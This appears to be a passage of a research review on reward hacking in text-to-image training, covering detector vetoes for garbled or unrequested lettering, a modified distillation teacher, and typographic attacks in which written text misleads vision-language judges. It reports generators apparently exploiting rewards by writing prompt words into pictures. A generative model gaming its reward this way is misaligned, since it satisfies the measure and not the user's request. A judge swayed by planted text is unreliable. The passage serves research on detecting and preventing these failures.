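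After finding garbled and unrequested text among their trained generator's failures, Ban and colleagues added a veto and left the preference reward unchanged. The VLM Qwen3.6-27B checks every picture for garbled, misspelt or meaningless text, and for text accidentally repeated many times. A second detector checks for pictures that have become more photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style.

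The training program first expresses each picture's preference reward as a number of standard deviations $z$ above or below the average of the current batch. If a detector finds a fault, $v$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward used for training is

$$\bar z=z-v\cdot\max(z,0)$$

Suppose the generator makes three pictures of a turtle on a beach that score equally on the other rewards. A vivid picture with a garbled sign has a preference reward of 1.8, a plain picture has 0.6, and a dull picture with garbled text has -0.4. Training would favour the vivid picture most without the veto, which lowers that picture's reward to 0, below the plain picture's 0.6. The dull picture stays at -0.4 because the veto only cancels positive rewards.

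Ban and colleagues chose not to reward pictures for passing the checks, because a generator can then raise its total reward just by satisfying the detectors, for example by leaving out anything that might carry text. Their results support this choice. The table shows how often pictures from the trained FLUX.2-dev beat those from the original in comparisons by a Gemini model.

| Training | With the Arena reward | With PickScore |
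|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Detector results as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Detector results as a veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Average of the no-detector and veto models | 0.660 | 0.626 |

The veto did much better than the added reward, but no better than training without detectors. The 95% confidence intervals for the two Arena results, 0.642 and 0.635, overlap almost completely. A second judge, GPT-5.4, rated the veto slightly higher when the Arena reward was used (0.567 against 0.561) and training without detectors slightly higher when PickScore was used (0.611 against 0.585).

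The veto seems to have improved the lettering and made other things worse. Clean text accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins, compared with 3% for the model trained without detectors. But the veto model clearly lost to the original generator on 234 of the 1,000 test prompts, compared with 204 for the model trained without detectors. Ban and colleagues got the best results by averaging the weight changes from the two training runs, which requires both runs. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run alone gave only 0.644 and 0.561, so the improvement depended on combining models trained in different ways.

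These results cover both detectors and overall quality, and Ban and colleagues didn't count pictures with unwanted text before and after. The text detector also doesn't check for unrequested words that are spelled correctly, so it would pass a picture with "turtle" written neatly across the sky.

Ban and colleagues' reward against unrequested additions could penalise that word, but it applies only to prompts that call for strict adherence. When they applied it to every prompt, the win rate fell from 0.642 to 0.605 with the Arena reward and from 0.581 to 0.520 with PickScore. In one example, the background turned into a flat white field. Asking only about unrequested words might avoid this, but it would still require a reliable way to tell which prompts allow unrequested text.

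### Following the teacher more precisely

Wang and colleagues reduced unrequested prompt words in pictures without changing any reward. The expert that teaches StepX-OPD normally supplies only the direction in which it would change the student's unfinished picture at that moment. But StepX-OPD finishes a picture in four steps, so each step covers a large part of the denoising, and the right direction may change during a step.

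In the modified version, the expert continues to a finished picture in $K$ short steps and works out a new direction $v_k$ at each one. The student then learns from the average:

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}v_k$$

This average points from the unfinished picture to the finished one the expert would produce. Computing it added 4.33 seconds to each of the 500 training steps that used it, or 4.8% of ordinary training time.

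| | Standard teacher | Modified teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with prompt words, no text expected (of 4,899) | 94 | 84 |
| Pictures with prompt words, slogans (of 400) | 328 | 244 |
| Accuracy of requested text | 0.899 | 0.895 |
| GenEval score | 0.944 | 0.945 |

A drop from 94 to 84 could easily be chance, and 84 is still four times the original generator's 21. The count also fell in two other versions of the student, from 101 to 87 and from 71 to 70. The drop for slogans is too large to be chance and came with almost no loss of accuracy on requested text. However, the experts themselves are unchanged, so if an expert writes prompt words because of its reward, a student that copies it more precisely should learn to write them too.

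Users can also ask for a picture without text, but generators don't always leave it out. Wang and colleagues cite TangPoetryBench, a 2026 benchmark whose prompts include an instruction not to add text. Of 1,280 pictures, 119 still had a problem with text, such as words copied from the prompt or garbled characters.

### Would a VLM-based reward solve the problem?

Replacing CLIP with a VLM would probably reduce the reward for single words, because a VLM can take into account whether the prompt asked for lettering, which a single cosine similarity can't do. But a VLM that reads well can also be misled by text, so the reward could become sensitive to claims in longer passages.

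In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) asked four VLMs to identify things such as dog breeds and car models. They wrote a wrong name in white space above and below each picture, so the text didn't cover any of it. They picked the name at random in one version, and in another they had GPT-4V suggest a misleading name and a sentence to make it convincing.

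| Model | No text | Random wrong name | Misleading name with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 22.4% |

GPT-4V lost little accuracy when the added text was a random name, but more than half when the text included a plausible argument for a wrong answer. MiniGPT-4 lost the least accuracy, probably because it is poor at reading text. Telling the models to ignore the text helped GPT-4V most and LLaVA a little, but made the other two worse. None recovered its original accuracy.

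These models are old, and Westerhoff and colleagues' sticky notes rarely misled GPT-4o, but more capable models aren't always harder to mislead. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, wrote misleading text on pictures that VLMs had to classify as real or AI-generated. Larger models tended to be more accurate on unaltered pictures, but the attacks succeeded against them more often. Models were generally easier to mislead when they reasoned before answering.

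In both studies the text contradicts the right answer, but a generator exploiting a reward would write text that agrees with the prompt. Hwang and colleagues' test is closer to that situation, and in it a keyword raised the newer judges' scores only modestly. A longer text might raise them more. Black and colleagues' generator may already have earned a reward by writing "sixx ttutttas" on a picture of eight turtles, and newer generators spell much better.

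Ban and colleagues' Arena reward, which comes from a VLM trained on millions of human votes, was not enough by itself. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on that reward alone, the trained model beat the original in only 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 41.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. They got better results by also asking a VLM specific questions about each picture. However, the Arena reward and the text detector both use Qwen3.6-27B, so lettering that this model misjudges could earn a high preference reward and also escape the veto.
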